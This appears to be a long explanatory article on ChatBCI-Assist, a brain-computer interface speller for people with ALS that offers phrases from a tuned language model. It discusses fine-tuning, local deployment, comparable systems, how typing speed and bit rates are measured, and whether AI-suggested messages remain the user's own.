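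Users can miss a useful suggestion when they have less time to read. *Dynamic time window mechanism for time synchronous VEP-based BCIs* reports that first-time users of another flicker-based speller sometimes overlooked suggested words from its dictionary. This is partly why some of them typed single words without suggestions faster than sentences with suggestions. The study proposes making the suggestions more prominent and giving some users more time to look at them.

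## What it means to tune the model to the needs of people with ALS

A suggestion saves selections only if it fits what the user wants to express. Large language models first learn from websites and books, where few sentences resemble a request to a carer. Łysoń credits ChatBCI-Assist's success to the Rutgers team adapting its model to messages about the needs of people with ALS. Developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

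### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, also called its weights. Developers first collect messages of the kind they want. For each message, a computer works out the probability that the model gives to every word after the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole message, and its negative logarithm is the loss:

loss = −ln [P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …]

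The loss is larger when the model gives the message a lower probability. For each weight, the computer calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the model gives higher probabilities to messages like the examples.

The following numbers are invented.

| Word | Probability before tuning | Probability after tuning |
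|---|---|---|
| GIVE, as the first word | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ME, after GIVE | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| WATER, after GIVE ME | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The whole phrase | 0.001 | 0.0108 |

No word in the phrase became more than three times as probable, but the whole phrase became about eleven times as probable because the words' gains multiply. Tuning may therefore matter more for a speller that offers whole phrases than for one that offers single words.

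All predictions depend on the same weights, so training on examples about water can also make GIVE ME JUICE more probable, even if no example mentions juice. But the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, so other continuations must become less probable. Too much training on a small set of examples can leave the model repeating them and predicting everything else badly.

Good examples are hard to find because the real conversations of people who use communication aids are private. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, Gaines and Vertanen (2025) rated a large collection of ordinary sentences for their likely usefulness in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the field that develops aids for people who cannot rely on speech. They then fine-tuned models on the result. Developers can also limit which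 weights they change. In *Refining Text Input for Augmentative and Alternative Communication AAC Devices*, Yusufali (2024) analysed models layer by layer to find a better way to tune them for word prediction.

### Instructions instead of training

ChatBCI, the forerunner, steered GPT-3.5 with a fixed written instruction and left the model's weights unchanged. Hong and colleagues say they designed the instruction through "manual fine-tuning", by which they mean rewording it until most replies had a format the program could split into keys.

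An instruction can also adapt a model to a group. For example, adding "The user has ALS and is talking to a carer" would probably move requests for help to the top of the list. Carìa notes that large models can adjust to a new task from examples or context in their input, without changing their parameters. Developers can rewrite an instruction in a minute, but the model has to process it with every query, and small models tend to follow instructions less reliably. Fine-tuning takes more work at the start, but its effect lasts.

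Hong and colleagues gave the model instructions instead of tuning it, to avoid that work. They argued that earlier spellers with language models were more expensive to deploy because they needed extra time, software and hardware to build a text collection and to train and run the model. MindChat, which Wang and colleagues built on GPT-4o, also gave useful suggestions using only instructions and dialogue. The case for tuning is stronger when the model must be small enough to run on the user's own computer, as in ChatBCI-Assist.

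### From "I want water" to "give me water"

Łysoń and 张 both illustrate the new system with a request for water. In Łysoń's example, someone who wants to convey "I want water" can pick "give me water". 张 gives the suggested phrase as "please pour me a glass of water". Both are probably translating the same English example.

Neither of them names the base model or gives its size. They also do not describe the messages used for tuning, or say who wrote them or how many there were. Łysoń writes only that the team "adapted" the model, which most likely means fine-tuning but could also mean a written instruction. It is also unclear how many keys hold suggestions, and whether the other person's words reach the model through a microphone or a keyboard.

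The following invented example uses the forerunner's procedure to fill some of these gaps. A carer asks, "What can I get you?" The program gives the model this question and an empty reply. Requests are likely answers to the question, and tuning has made requests for care even more likely, so the keys might show GIVE ME WATER, TURN ME OVER and NOTHING, THANK YOU. The user, who was about to spell "I want water", attends to GIVE ME WATER, and the computer enters the phrase. This takes one selection instead of the 12 needed to spell "I want water".

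The program then runs the model again with the phrase in its input. The old suggestions disappear, and the keys might now show PLEASE or WITH A STRAW.

If nobody has asked a question, the model has less to go on, and water may not be among the first suggestions. The user could then begin to spell:

| Text so far | Suggestions on the keys | The user selects |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | HELLO, THANK YOU, COME HERE | I |
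| I | I WANT, I AM COLD, I NEED HELP | I WANT |
| I WANT | WATER, TO SLEEP, TO SIT UP | WATER |

This takes three selections and produces the user's original wording.

Łysoń and 张 report experiments comparing ChatBCI-Assist with dictionary prediction, which differs from it in several ways. A fair test of tuning would compare the same model before and after tuning, with the same screen and flashes. Without such a test, Łysoń's claim that the success is due to the adapted model goes further than the results he reports.

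### A group, a conversation and a person

"Personalised" suggestions can come from three sources. The first is tuning to a group, which happens before anyone uses the system and gives every user the same model. The second is the context of the current message, which affects suggestions only while its words remain in the model's input. The third is one person's habits. Learning them requires a lasting record of that person's messages, which the program can count, search, add to the model's input or use for further training.

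SwiftKey improved word prediction for the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had ALS, by having its software learn his vocabulary, according to ITPro's *Stephen Hawking's communication tech bags Intel upgrade*. ChatBCI-Assist may not do anything similar. It bases its suggestions on earlier choices, which could be the words of the current message or a record kept over weeks. Neither Łysoń nor 张 describes a system that changes with use.

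Group tuning works well for common messages such as requests for pain relief. Many people with ALS may need to write "My back hurts" or "Can I have something for the pain?", so a good set of examples would contain similar messages. If a nurse has just asked where it hurts, the context makes BACK or LEG more likely. But only a personal record would include the fact that a particular user takes a certain medicine in the evening and calls it "the blue one".

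Tuning may even make jokes harder to type. If the examples are mostly requests and answers about care, the model will give less probability to everything else, including punchlines, which work because they are unexpected. Context helps if the joke reuses a word that someone has just used. A personal record helps with a joke the user has told before, but the user will still have to spell much of a new one.

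Group tuning can't help with a grandchild's name, because other people's messages don't reveal that this user's granddaughter is called Saoirse. After an S, the keys will probably offer SORRY and SLEEP. If Saoirse's mother has just typed "Saoirse phoned this morning" into the conversation, the model can pick up the name from there. If she said it aloud, speech-recognition software might write it as "Seersha", and the model would then suggest the wrong spelling. A personal record solves the problem after the user has spelled the name once. So would a short list of names that the family enters at the start, which can help more with messages like this than a better language model.

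### Running the model on the user's own computer

A record of somebody's pain, medicines and family is sensitive, and so is the text a model uses to make suggestions. The first ChatBCI sent every change in the text to OpenAI, so OpenAI would have received even sentences that the user started and then deleted.

The model in ChatBCI-Assist runs on a local computer. 张 points out that private details about health, bodily needs and personal life therefore do not have to be sent over the internet, and that the system keeps working when the connection is unstable. During an outage, a user of the first ChatBCI could still have typed, but would have had to spell out every word. A local model also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a company can alter or withdraw an online model. Running the model locally does not protect messages from people with access to the computer, so any stored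 record would still need a password or encryption.

A model that runs on the user's own computer is limited in size. Each weight is commonly stored in two bytes, so the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, takes up about 0.23 gigabytes and fits on almost any computer. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary laptop. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces this to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The computer also has to produce suggestions quickly enough that the user does not wait for them.

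A small model seems to be enough for single words. In the simulations of *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, GPT-2 did as well as a far larger model. *Evaluation Of P300 Speller Performance Using Large Language Models* (2024) also used simulations and found that advanced language models came within 5% of the best possible performance. Model size may matter more for replies in a conversation. In MindChat, health-care replies needed about 20% more selections with the smaller version of GPT-4o. Tuning a small model to the messages its users need might avoid some of those extra selections, but Wang and colleagues did not tune either model.

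### SpeakFaster and initials

Researchers at Google and their partners tuned models for SpeakFaster, a system for people who type with their eyes. A user who wants to write "I saw him play in the bedroom" types only the initials, ISHPITB. After every letter, the model proposes five full phrases that fit the initials and the conversation so far. If the right one appears after the seventh letter, the user selects it and has written a 29-character sentence in eight actions.

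*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to continue if the phrase the user wants does not appear. The user can spell out all or part of one word, such as BEDR for "bedroom", to narrow the suggestions. If a suggestion has only one wrong word, such as "backyard" instead of "bedroom", the user can select that word to see alternatives that start with the same letter. Each method uses a separate model.

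The team fine-tuned each model on about 1.8 million examples they had generated from four public collections of English conversations. Each example contained a piece of dialogue, an abbreviation and the full phrase. This tuning prepared the models to expand abbreviations, not to meet the particular needs of people with ALS. SpeakFaster differs in this way from the Rutgers project Łysoń describes, although both adapted a model for the same group of users.

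In a simulation with an ideal user, SpeakFaster saved up to 65.7% of motor actions, counting every key press and every click on a suggestion. A conventional predictive keyboard saved 48.2%. At these rates, the user would need about 34 actions per 100 characters with SpeakFaster and 52 with the conventional keyboard. Cai and colleagues report in the paper's abstract that SpeakFaster saves 57% more actions, but 65.7% is only 36% more than 48.2%, and elsewhere they describe the gain as 30 to 40%.

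When users typed only initials, including earlier dialogue in the input was at least as important as tuning the model. Initials were enough for about two thirds of the replies, all ten words or fewer, but that share fell by about half when the dialogue was left out.

Two people with ALS then tested the system with their eye trackers and wrote 29 to 60% faster than with ordinary word suggestions. Nineteen people who did not need a communication aid used it on a mobile device and also saved many key presses, but their speed changed little. Pressing a key with a healthy thumb is quick and easy, so the time spent reading suggestions can cancel the benefit. Gaze typing is slower and more tiring, so each saved action helps more. The size of the gain is uncertain with only two users, but the result is encouraging for P300 spellers, where each selection takes even longer.

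However, initials would be riskier in a P300 speller. If each selection were correct 90% of the time, all seven letters of ISHPITB would be correct only 48% of the time (0.9⁷), and a wrong initial would lead the model to different phrases. Errors in a whole word are easier for a reader or a program to recognise because there are more letters to go on.

### ACAT and its tuned model

Intel developed the Assistive Context-Aware Toolkit (ACAT) for Hawking and later released it as open-source software. Version 2.0 added a BCI for people who are fully locked in. It works with a "relatively low-cost" EEG kit, according to Intel's *Releases*. Because ACAT combines scalp recordings with a tuned language model, it is closer to ChatBCI-Assist than SpeakFaster is.

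Intel has also published the details that are missing for ChatBCI-Assist. Its *Model Card for AAC_GPT2* lists the smallest GPT-2 as the base model and describes the training data as messages that paid online workers wrote in the style of people who use communication aids. Using these messages solves the privacy problem, but the workers had to imagine what such a person would want to write. Healthy people may think of asking for water or reporting pain but overlook things that matter to someone who has lived with ALS for years.

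Intel's *Assistive Computing* promotes the fine-tuned models for "personalized sentence completion". But the model card describes a static model, which does not change as a person uses it, so any adaptation to the individual must come from the context or from other parts of the software. Intel's *Assistive Context-Aware Toolkit (ACAT)* lists such parts, including databases of word sequences, a search for sentences with similar meaning, and safety filters. The supplied models work only in English, though developers can add others.

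Fine-tuning also changed the tone of the model's output. The average score on an automatic toxicity scale fell from 0.378 for the original GPT-2 to 0.244 after tuning, and to 0.136 when Intel added a filter and a program that ranks suggestions by relevance. The profanity score fell from 0.299 to 0.082. Users should therefore see fewer unwanted insults among the suggestions, but those who want to swear or tell a rude joke will more often have to spell it out.

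The model card gives no figures for keystroke savings, so it does not show how much the tuning improves prediction. It lists medical applications and high-stakes situations among the foreseeable misuses, and a request for pain relief can be both. As a safeguard, Intel has the user choose, edit and confirm every message. This safeguard is most laborious for the people who depend on it most, because each edit in a P300 speller requires further selections.

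## How fast it was and what the speeds measure

Rutgers calls ChatBCI-Assist "one of the fastest" noninvasive interfaces of its kind in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The evidence is an experiment in which the ten healthy volunteers took two tests. Copy-spelling required them to reproduce a given sentence exactly, while semantic spelling accepted any wording that kept the sentence's meaning. If the sentence is "I want water", selecting GIVE ME WATER is an error in copy-spelling but completes the task in semantic spelling.

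### The experiment

| Test | Characters a minute | Compared with dictionary prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-spelling | 19.7 | Nearly twice as fast |
| Semantic spelling | 30.7 | Nearly three times as fast |

Łysoń and 张 report the same multiples, but neither gives the speed with dictionary prediction. Half of 19.7 is 9.9 and a third of 30.7 is 10.2, so if these speeds were "nearly" twice and "nearly" three times as fast, the speed with dictionary prediction was a little over 10 characters a minute, perhaps 10.5. The two estimates are so close that the researchers may have measured dictionary prediction only once, in copy-spelling, and used that speed for both comparisons.

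Being free to reword a sentence also helps people who type with a dictionary. Suppose each selection takes 10.46 seconds, as it would on the forerunner with three repetitions, and there are no errors. Copying "I want water" with word completion takes six selections (I, space, W, WANT, W, WATER), or 63 seconds. A user who only has to keep the meaning can select W and then WATER, which takes 21 seconds. If the dictionary users had to copy while the ChatBCI-Assist users could paraphrase, some of the threefold advantage came from the easier task.

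The volunteers found ChatBCI-Assist less tiring, according to Łysoń, and easier to operate and learn, according to 张. This is plausible, since they had to concentrate on fewer keys for each sentence. But neither article gives the rating scale, the scores or the order of the tests. In the forerunner's experiment, the letter-by-letter test always came after the copying test with suggestions. A similar order here would have made the older method seem more tiring than it was. The volunteers could presumably also tell which version was new.

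The articles also leave out the accuracy and the differences between participants, which can be large. When Hong and colleagues tested the forerunner, the slowest volunteer copied 1.06 characters a minute with suggestions and the fastest copied 4.73. The average was 2.76. A few very fast results can also raise an average of speeds considerably. In an invented example, a user writes nine sentences at 14.3 characters a minute and the tenth at 178, by finding the whole sentence on one key. The average of the ten speeds is 30.7, more than twice the user's speed on the other nine sentences.

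Neither article makes clear whether the dictionary users also had adaptive stopping. If they had a fixed number of repetitions, the time saved by adaptive stopping would be wrongly counted as a gain from the language model. The estimated speed is somewhat reassuring, because the dictionary users must have made selections faster than the forerunner's 24.56 seconds each. At that rate, even perfect prediction of every word in the forerunner's test sentences would have produced only about 10 characters a minute, and perfect word completion about 5. A real dictionary is far from perfect. The users may have had adaptive stopping, or just a shorter fixed schedule.

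### Selections a minute and characters per selection

A typing speed is the product of two factors:

characters a minute = selections a minute × characters per selection

The count of selections includes errors and deletions, while the count of characters includes only those in the finished text. Better reading of the EEG mainly raises the first factor, and better suggestions mainly raise the second.

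The forerunner's results show how much the two can diverge. The figures below use the combined totals of all seven volunteers in Hong and colleagues' experiment, so the speeds differ slightly from the averages of the volunteers' individual speeds.

| Task | Selections a minute | Characters per selection | Characters a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying letter by letter | 1.59 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Copying with suggestions | 1.60 | 1.55 | 2.48 |
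| Improvising with suggestions | 1.52 | 5.68 | 8.66 |

The volunteers typed more than nine times as fast when improvising as when copying letter by letter, even though they made slightly fewer selections a minute. The whole increase came from typing more characters per selection, partly because there were fewer errors and deletions.

A language model can also affect the first factor. It can shorten the flashing when adaptive stopping is used, or add time for producing and reading suggestions. The forerunner repeated the flashes a fixed number of times, so its model could not shorten a selection.

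For ChatBCI-Assist, Łysoń and 张 report only the product. The next table shows how different systems could reach the same speeds. Its last three columns give the characters per selection that each result would require, assuming 10.5 characters a minute for the dictionary.

| Time per selection | Selections a minute | Dictionary | Copy-spelling | Semantic spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.56 s | 2.4 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 12.6 |
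| 10.46 s | 5.7 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 4.4 s | 13.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The dictionary column helps narrow down the selection time. A dictionary could hardly yield 4.3 characters per selection. A yield of 0.8 would mean that users made many mistakes, since spelling letter by letter without errors yields 1. In the MindChat study by Wang and colleagues, dictionary prediction saved 36 to 43% of selections, which corresponds to 1.6 to 1.8 characters per selection if there are no errors. A selection time of about ten seconds therefore fits best if the volunteers made few errors, and a shorter time if they made more. This is a rough estimate, and a published count of selections would be more reliable.

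### One choice at four speeds

At 10.46 seconds per selection, a thirsty user could make the same request in several ways:

| What the user does | Selections | Seconds | Characters a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spells WATER | 5 | 52.3 | 5.7 |
| Chooses the key WATER | 1 | 10.5 | 29 |
| Chooses the key GIVE ME WATER | 1 | 10.5 | 75 |
| Chooses the key PLEASE POUR ME A GLASS OF WATER | 1 | 10.5 | 178 |

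The longest phrase has 31 characters including spaces, so choosing it in 10.46 seconds counts as 178 characters per minute (31 × 60 ÷ 10.46). The user chooses it the same way as WATER, by attending to one key until the flashes stop, and the computer adds up the same kind of scores from the same number of flashes. Changing a key's label from WATER to this phrase therefore makes the typing speed six times as high without changing the brain signal or how the computer reads it.

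Choosing WATER as a whole word instead of spelling it raises the typing speed about fivefold and saves the user 42 seconds and four selections. Measuring speed in characters a minute doesn't show how this gain differs from the later ones, which save no time. They may still be worth having, since a full sentence is more polite and less ambiguous than a single word.

Łysoń warns that the tripled typing speed does not mean the system reads the brain three times as fast. In semantic spelling, he explains, the AI can prepare most of the message, so the text grows faster than the number of conscious choices. If the system read the brain three times as fast, users could make three times as many selections a minute with the same screen and accuracy. Neither he nor 张 reports such an increase.

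In the two ChatBCI-Assist tests, the volunteers used the same system but were 1.56 times as fast in semantic spelling as in copy-spelling. They were faster because they could accept phrases that they would have had to reject when copying, not because their brain signals were clearer.

### Bits per minute

The information transfer rate was designed to measure how quickly a user's choices convey information, whatever the keys contain. It combines the number of options, the accuracy and the time per selection. A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among four such options conveys two bits, and a choice among 40 conveys log₂ 40, or about 5.32 bits.

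Errors reduce this amount. If the computer is right 90% of the time and selects H, the user probably wanted H but may have wanted any of the other 39 keys. The formula subtracts this remaining uncertainty. With N keys, accuracy P and T seconds per selection, it is

B = log₂ N + P × log₂ P + (1 − P) × log₂ [(1 − P) ÷ (N − 1)]

information transfer rate = B × 60 ÷ T

where B is the number of bits per selection. The second and third terms are negative. For 40 keys, 90% accuracy and the forerunner's 24.56 seconds,

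B = 5.32 − 0.14 − 0.86 = 4.32 bits per selection

4.32 × 60 ÷ 24.56 = 10.6 bits per minute

This result is ordinary by historical standards. *Brain Computer Interface Technology*, a review of the field's first international meeting, gave maximum rates of 5 to 25 bits per minute for the systems of its time. Perfect accuracy would raise the example's rate only to 13 bits per minute. Tripling the rate with the same keys would require much faster selections.

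In the water example, all four ways of making the request have the same information transfer rate. With 40 keys, no errors and 10.46 seconds per selection, the rate is 30.5 bits per minute, whether a key enters one letter or 31 characters. The rate therefore shows that the computer reads the brain equally well in each case. But it does not reflect the 42 seconds that a word key saves, so it cannot replace a measure of how quickly people communicate.

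The bit rate can also be misleading about accuracy. A speller that needs only 10.46 seconds per selection but gets half of them wrong has a rate of 9.6 bits per minute, almost the same as in the example with 90% accuracy. A user who corrects every error gets a correct letter about every 31 seconds at 90% accuracy, but never finishes the message at 50%. The formula measures how much information an ideal code could extract from the selections, and deleting wrong letters one at a time is much less efficient than such a code.

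Another difficulty comes from the language model. The formula assumes that the user is equally likely to want any of the keys. If the model has already given WATER a probability of 70%, the choice of WATER adds little to what the computer knew:

log₂ (1 ÷ 0.7) = 0.5 bits

Choosing HELP, with a probability of 10%, would add 3.3 bits. The formula assigns the same number of bits to both choices. When predictions are good, more of the user's selections confirm the model's predictions, so the standard rate overstates what the user contributes.

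### The adjusted rates of 2024

The standard formula gives no credit for whole words, and Mora-Cortes and colleagues had suggested in 2014 that performance measures should take account of language models. Hong and colleagues tried to do this for the forerunner. They multiplied the rate by the average number of characters per selection:

adjusted rate = information transfer rate × (characters in the sentence ÷ selections)

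If every selection adds one letter, the adjusted rate equals the standard rate. Otherwise, it can be understood as the rate a letter-by-letter speller would need to produce the same text in the same time. That is a reasonable way to compare output, but the adjusted rate then no longer measures information from the user, even though it is still given in bits per minute.

Hong and colleagues calculated one version of the rate with 28 options, the 26 letters plus the space and enter keys. In the water example, at 10.46 seconds per selection and perfect accuracy, this version gives 138 bits per minute for choosing WATER and 855 for choosing the 31-character phrase. A person making one choice among 40 keys at that pace can convey at most 30.5 bits per minute.

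The second version includes the suggestions among the options, but it counts each of their characters as an option instead of each key. In the copying task, the ten suggestions contained 45.6 characters on average, so this version counted about 74 options on a screen with 40 keys, even though users could only select whole suggestions. If the same ten keys held phrases of 20 characters each, the formula would count 228 options. Longer suggestions raise the result in two ways, by increasing the number of options and the number of characters per selection. The first effect is much smaller because the formula takes the logarithm of the number of options.

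The treatment of errors is even more generous. For the copying task, Hong and colleagues defined accuracy as the share of correct characters in the finished sentence. This was 100% for everyone who used suggestions, although about 11% of their selections were wrong. The errors still lowered the adjusted rate somewhat, because deletions and repeated attempts reduce the characters per selection. In the improvising task, errors did not lower the rate, because the volunteers did not have to correct them and Hong and colleagues assumed perfect accuracy, on the grounds that users always choose from the words presented.

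But users can attend to one word and get another. The volunteers reported their wrong selections afterwards, and their accuracy averaged 93%. The adjusted rate counts a wrong word as much as a right one of the same length, and counts a longer wrong word for more. One volunteer wrote "His friends were caring supportive and loyal" in seven selections, one of them wrong, and the adjusted rate for this text, 73.8 bits per minute, is the same as if all seven had been right.

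The table compares the published adjusted rates with standard rates calculated from the average selection accuracies. The standard rates use 40 keys with suggestions, 30 without, and the same 24.56 seconds per selection.

| Task | Selection accuracy | Standard rate | Adjusted, 28 options | Adjusted, with suggested characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying letter by letter | 78% | 7.5 | 6.7 | – |
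| Copying with suggestions | 89% | 10.3 | 20.1 | 26.3 |
| Improvising with suggestions | 93% | 11.2 | 64.8 | 83.5 |

From the first row to the last, the adjusted rate with 28 options rises almost tenfold, while the standard rate rises by half because of better accuracy and the additional keys. All these rates are too high because they use the scheduled time per selection. The volunteers actually took about 37 seconds per selection when copying and 39 when improvising, which would lower the 64.8 bits per minute to about 40.

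Hong and colleagues compare their result for improvising with two earlier spellers that reached 59 and 72 bits per minute, and conclude that their speller does as well or better. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair because the screens and experiments differed. The main problem is that people using the earlier spellers had to copy given words. When the forerunner's users had to copy, their adjusted rate was only 20 to 26 bits per minute.

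Bits per minute may measure different things in different papers. In the simulations in *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, suggested words raised the rate from about 52 to 75 bits per minute with the same EEG recordings. This increase suggests that the measure there counts the text produced as well as the user's choices.

### When the meaning is enough

Before ChatBCI-Assist existed, Hong and colleagues argued for less restrictive tests. They said that most daily communication only needs to convey the same intention, thought or request, even in different words. A carer who reads "GIVE ME WATER" will bring the same glass as one who reads "I want water". If one phrase is the target and the other is suggested, copy-spelling makes the user reject the suggestion and keep spelling, which hardly anyone would do in real life. It therefore underestimates how useful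 whole-phrase suggestions are.

Copy-spelling also doesn't measure the time a user can save by being brief, because the text is fixed. In the dictionary example, being free to choose the wording cut the time for the request from 63 seconds to 21. Anyone who depends on such a system for every request would notice that difference more than a speed gain of a few characters a minute.

The main objection to semantic speed is about how to measure it. Somebody has to decide whether the typed sentence means the same as the intended one, and neither Łysoń nor 张 describes the rule. "I am thirsty" would probably pass for "I want water". But if the intended sentence is "My left leg hurts" and the user settles for MY LEG HURTS, a lenient judge might accept it and a strict one would not. A carer who has to reposition the leg needs to know which leg hurts. A lenient rule lets the user stop sooner and accept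 more suggestions, which raises the measured speed.

In a stricter test, researchers would show the finished message to someone who has not seen the original sentence and ask what they would do in response. The message would count as understood if their answer matched the original request. Researchers could then report the share of messages understood alongside the speed, as they do selection accuracy.

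The 30.7 characters a minute could refer to the text on the screen or to the sentence the user was supposed to convey. If the researchers counted the text on the screen, the rise from 19.7 to 30.7 characters a minute could have occurred because volunteers chose phrases 56% longer than the original sentences, even if each message took just as long. If they counted the original sentences, the same figures would mean that semantic spelling reduced the time per message by 36%. Łysoń refers to the characters of the finished message, which suggests that the count used the text on the screen.

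Counting the characters in the original sentence keeps longer phrases from scoring higher. "I want water" has 12 characters, so a user who conveys it in one selection of 10.46 seconds would score 69 characters a minute whether the user selected GIVE ME WATER or the 31-character request.

The measured speed also depends on the test sentences. Requests for water or pain relief have many acceptable wordings, and a model tuned to such messages will often suggest one of them. A sentence with a name, a time or a dose has far fewer acceptable wordings. A test of common requests would show the system at its best, and a user could not tell from the average speed how long it would take to write "Ask Saoirse to come at four".

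### A fairer comparison

Several measures together would cover all of this. The time from the first flash to a finished message, including corrections, shows how long a listener has to wait, and the share of messages understood shows whether the wait was worthwhile. Selections per minute and selection accuracy measure how well the system reads the user's choices. Comparing the number of selections per message with the number needed to spell it letter by letter shows how much the suggestions help. All of these measures should be available for each participant, since a system that works very well for six people and fails for four can have the same average as one that works moderately well for all ten.

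To separate the effect of the language model from that of adaptive stopping, a study would need four conditions: dictionary prediction with and without adaptive stopping, and the tuned model with and without it. The same people would complete all four in varying order, using the same screen, and would be allowed to paraphrase either in every condition or in none.

The forerunner's 8.53 characters a minute and ChatBCI-Assist's 30.7 are not directly comparable, although both come from tests that allowed some freedom of wording. The forerunner's volunteers had no set message to convey and could leave errors in the text. In ChatBCI-Assist's semantic spelling test, volunteers had to convey a given meaning, which is harder and closer to what a patient needs to do, so the ratio of 3.6 may understate the progress. But ChatBCI-Assist could also put whole phrases on a key and stop the flashes early,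 and different people used it, so the ratio does not measure the effect of any one change.

The copying results allow a fairer comparison, though the sentences and participants still differed. The average speed rose about sevenfold, from 2.76 characters a minute with the forerunner to 19.7 with ChatBCI-Assist. Dictionary prediction alone seems to have reached about 10.5 in the new experiment, nearly four times the forerunner's speed with GPT-3.5. A dictionary is unlikely to have made better suggestions than GPT-3.5, so most of that fourfold gain probably came from faster and more accurate selections. The tuned model then nearly doubled the speed. For copying, the faster selections therefore appear to have contributed more than the adapted model, to which Łysoń attributes the team's success.

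Rutgers's claim to be among the fastest can be checked against results from MindChat. Wang and colleagues' ten healthy participants took 98 seconds to copy an average message of roughly 27 characters with MindChat, or about 17 characters a minute. That is close to ChatBCI-Assist's 19.7, so "one of the fastest" is a fair description of the copying result. But the experiments are too different to rank the systems, because MindChat used a different brain response and an online model, and its users were all new to BCI spellers. Using the 30.7 to rank them would also be unfair because MindChat's users had to reproduce every message exactly.

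## Whose words the message contains

A user who wants water can now send a sentence composed entirely by a language model. There is a simple argument that the message is still the user's own. The user sees the phrase, selects it deliberately, and could have spelled something else, an option that both 张 and Łysoń point out. Selecting the phrase therefore amounts to saying it, just as people who sign a letter drafted by an assistant adopt its statements.

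The argument distinguishes composing a message from endorsing it. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, made the same distinction. He controls a computer through a Neuralink brain implant, and he used the chatbot Grok to write replies on the social network X. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said, as quoted in Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*.

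*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of BCIs that decode speech, calls an AI system a "co-author" when it paraphrases or predicts continuations. In those BCIs, the user tries to speak and the model fills in or changes words. A phrase speller gives the user more control because it shows the words before the user chooses them. "Co-author" fairly describes where the wording comes from in both cases, but the request for water is still the user's alone.

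### When the computer picks the wrong key

The argument assumes that the phrase on the screen is the one the user attended to, which is not always the case. *Online BCI typing using language model classifiers* tested a P300 speller in the homes of six people with ALS, and five of them typed with over 84% accuracy. At 84%, nearly one selection in six is wrong. A wrong letter looks like a typing error, but if the user attends to GIVE ME WATER and the computer selects TURN ME OVER, the carer sees a fluent sentence and has no reason to doubt it.

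The user can delete the phrase, but this only helps if nobody has acted on it yet. A speller could therefore hold each message back until the user selects a SEND key. Suppose that selections are right 90% of the time. Without a SEND key, 10% of phrases go out wrong. With one, a wrong phrase goes out if the user tries to delete it and the computer selects SEND instead. On a screen with 40 keys and evenly spread errors, the probability of this is

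0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 39 = 0.00026

or about one in 3,900. The real risk is higher, because users may overlook an error and because errors favour neighbouring keys. Even so, a SEND key is worth an extra selection, and using it is better evidence of endorsement than selecting the phrase.

A language model can also influence which key the computer selects, because it supplies the starting probabilities. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues measured this influence in a medRxiv preprint posted in August 2026 (DOI 10.64898/2026.08.20.26360941). According to Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026), they re-decoded recordings of 3,373 selections that 47 people with ALS had made with P300 spellers. They combined the EEG evidence with 25 different language models, from simple counts of five-item sequences to a model with 46.7 billion parameters.

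Both the EEG and the language model shift the probabilities of the keys, and the researchers calculated how much of the shift came from each. A simple way to picture such a split is to compare logarithms. If the language model doubles the odds of a letter and the EEG multiplies them by 1,000, the model's share is

ln 2 ÷ (ln 2 + ln 1,000) = 9%

The actual result was close to this invented one. On average across participants, the language model accounted for 8.6% of the shift and the EEG for 91.4% (95% confidence interval 89.6 to 93.4%). The median for the language model was only 2.9%, so a minority of cases with a much larger influence raised the average. In 4.4% of selections, the combined system chose the correct letter when the EEG alone would have missed it. The results were similar for 21 neural network models.

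The users' brain signals determined almost everything they typed, so these results are evidence against the heading under which Yesil Science discusses them, "The illusion of neural control". Even the 4.4% were letters the users wanted, which the language model helped the computer find. The more worrying cases are those in which the language model changed a letter that the EEG alone would have got right, and the 4.4% does not include them.

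The analysis also concerns single characters, so its 91% cannot be applied to ChatBCI-Assist's phrases. It measures who chose each key, not who wrote the text on it. In the ten-selection version of "I would like to have water", the user chose every word but spelled only 5 of the 26 characters. The language model supplied the other 21, or 81%. So the user can choose almost all of a message even when the model writes most of it. Because the researchers used existing recordings, they could not observe whether people change what they write when they see suggestions.

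### The price of refusing a phrase

Spelling "I am in pain" letter by letter takes 12 selections, or just over two minutes at 10.46 seconds each. Selecting I AM UNCOMFORTABLE takes about ten seconds, so a tired user may settle for it even if it is not quite right. In *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) expect users of communication aids to accept longer predictions more often as they tire. They propose recording when users accept a "close-enough" prediction and when they feel compelled to edit it. Typing speed does not measure this difference, and they warn that a high speed can hide a loss of the user's own voice or autonomy.

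A user who refuses a suggested phrase can still spell a single word instead of a whole sentence. PAIN takes four selections, or 42 seconds, and perhaps only two selections if the word appears among the suggestions after P. Removing the suggestions would not help a tired user, who would then have to spell everything or stay silent. Patients often describe their communication aids as slow and error-prone, and some give them up, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). An approximate message may be much better than none, but a listener should treat a phrase chosen by an exhausted person as good evidence of the subject and weaker evidence of the exact meaning.

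People who use communication aids disagree about this trade. *I, Robot?* (2025) cites research in which some were willing to give up a degree of authorship for speed when time was short, while others worried about authenticity and about AI changing how they saw themselves. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) reports that users accepted less control to make a joke sooner. Even a well-worded joke usually fails if it comes two minutes late. Frisch and colleagues cite another study in which users saw a basic link between the speed of communication and the dignity of the interaction.

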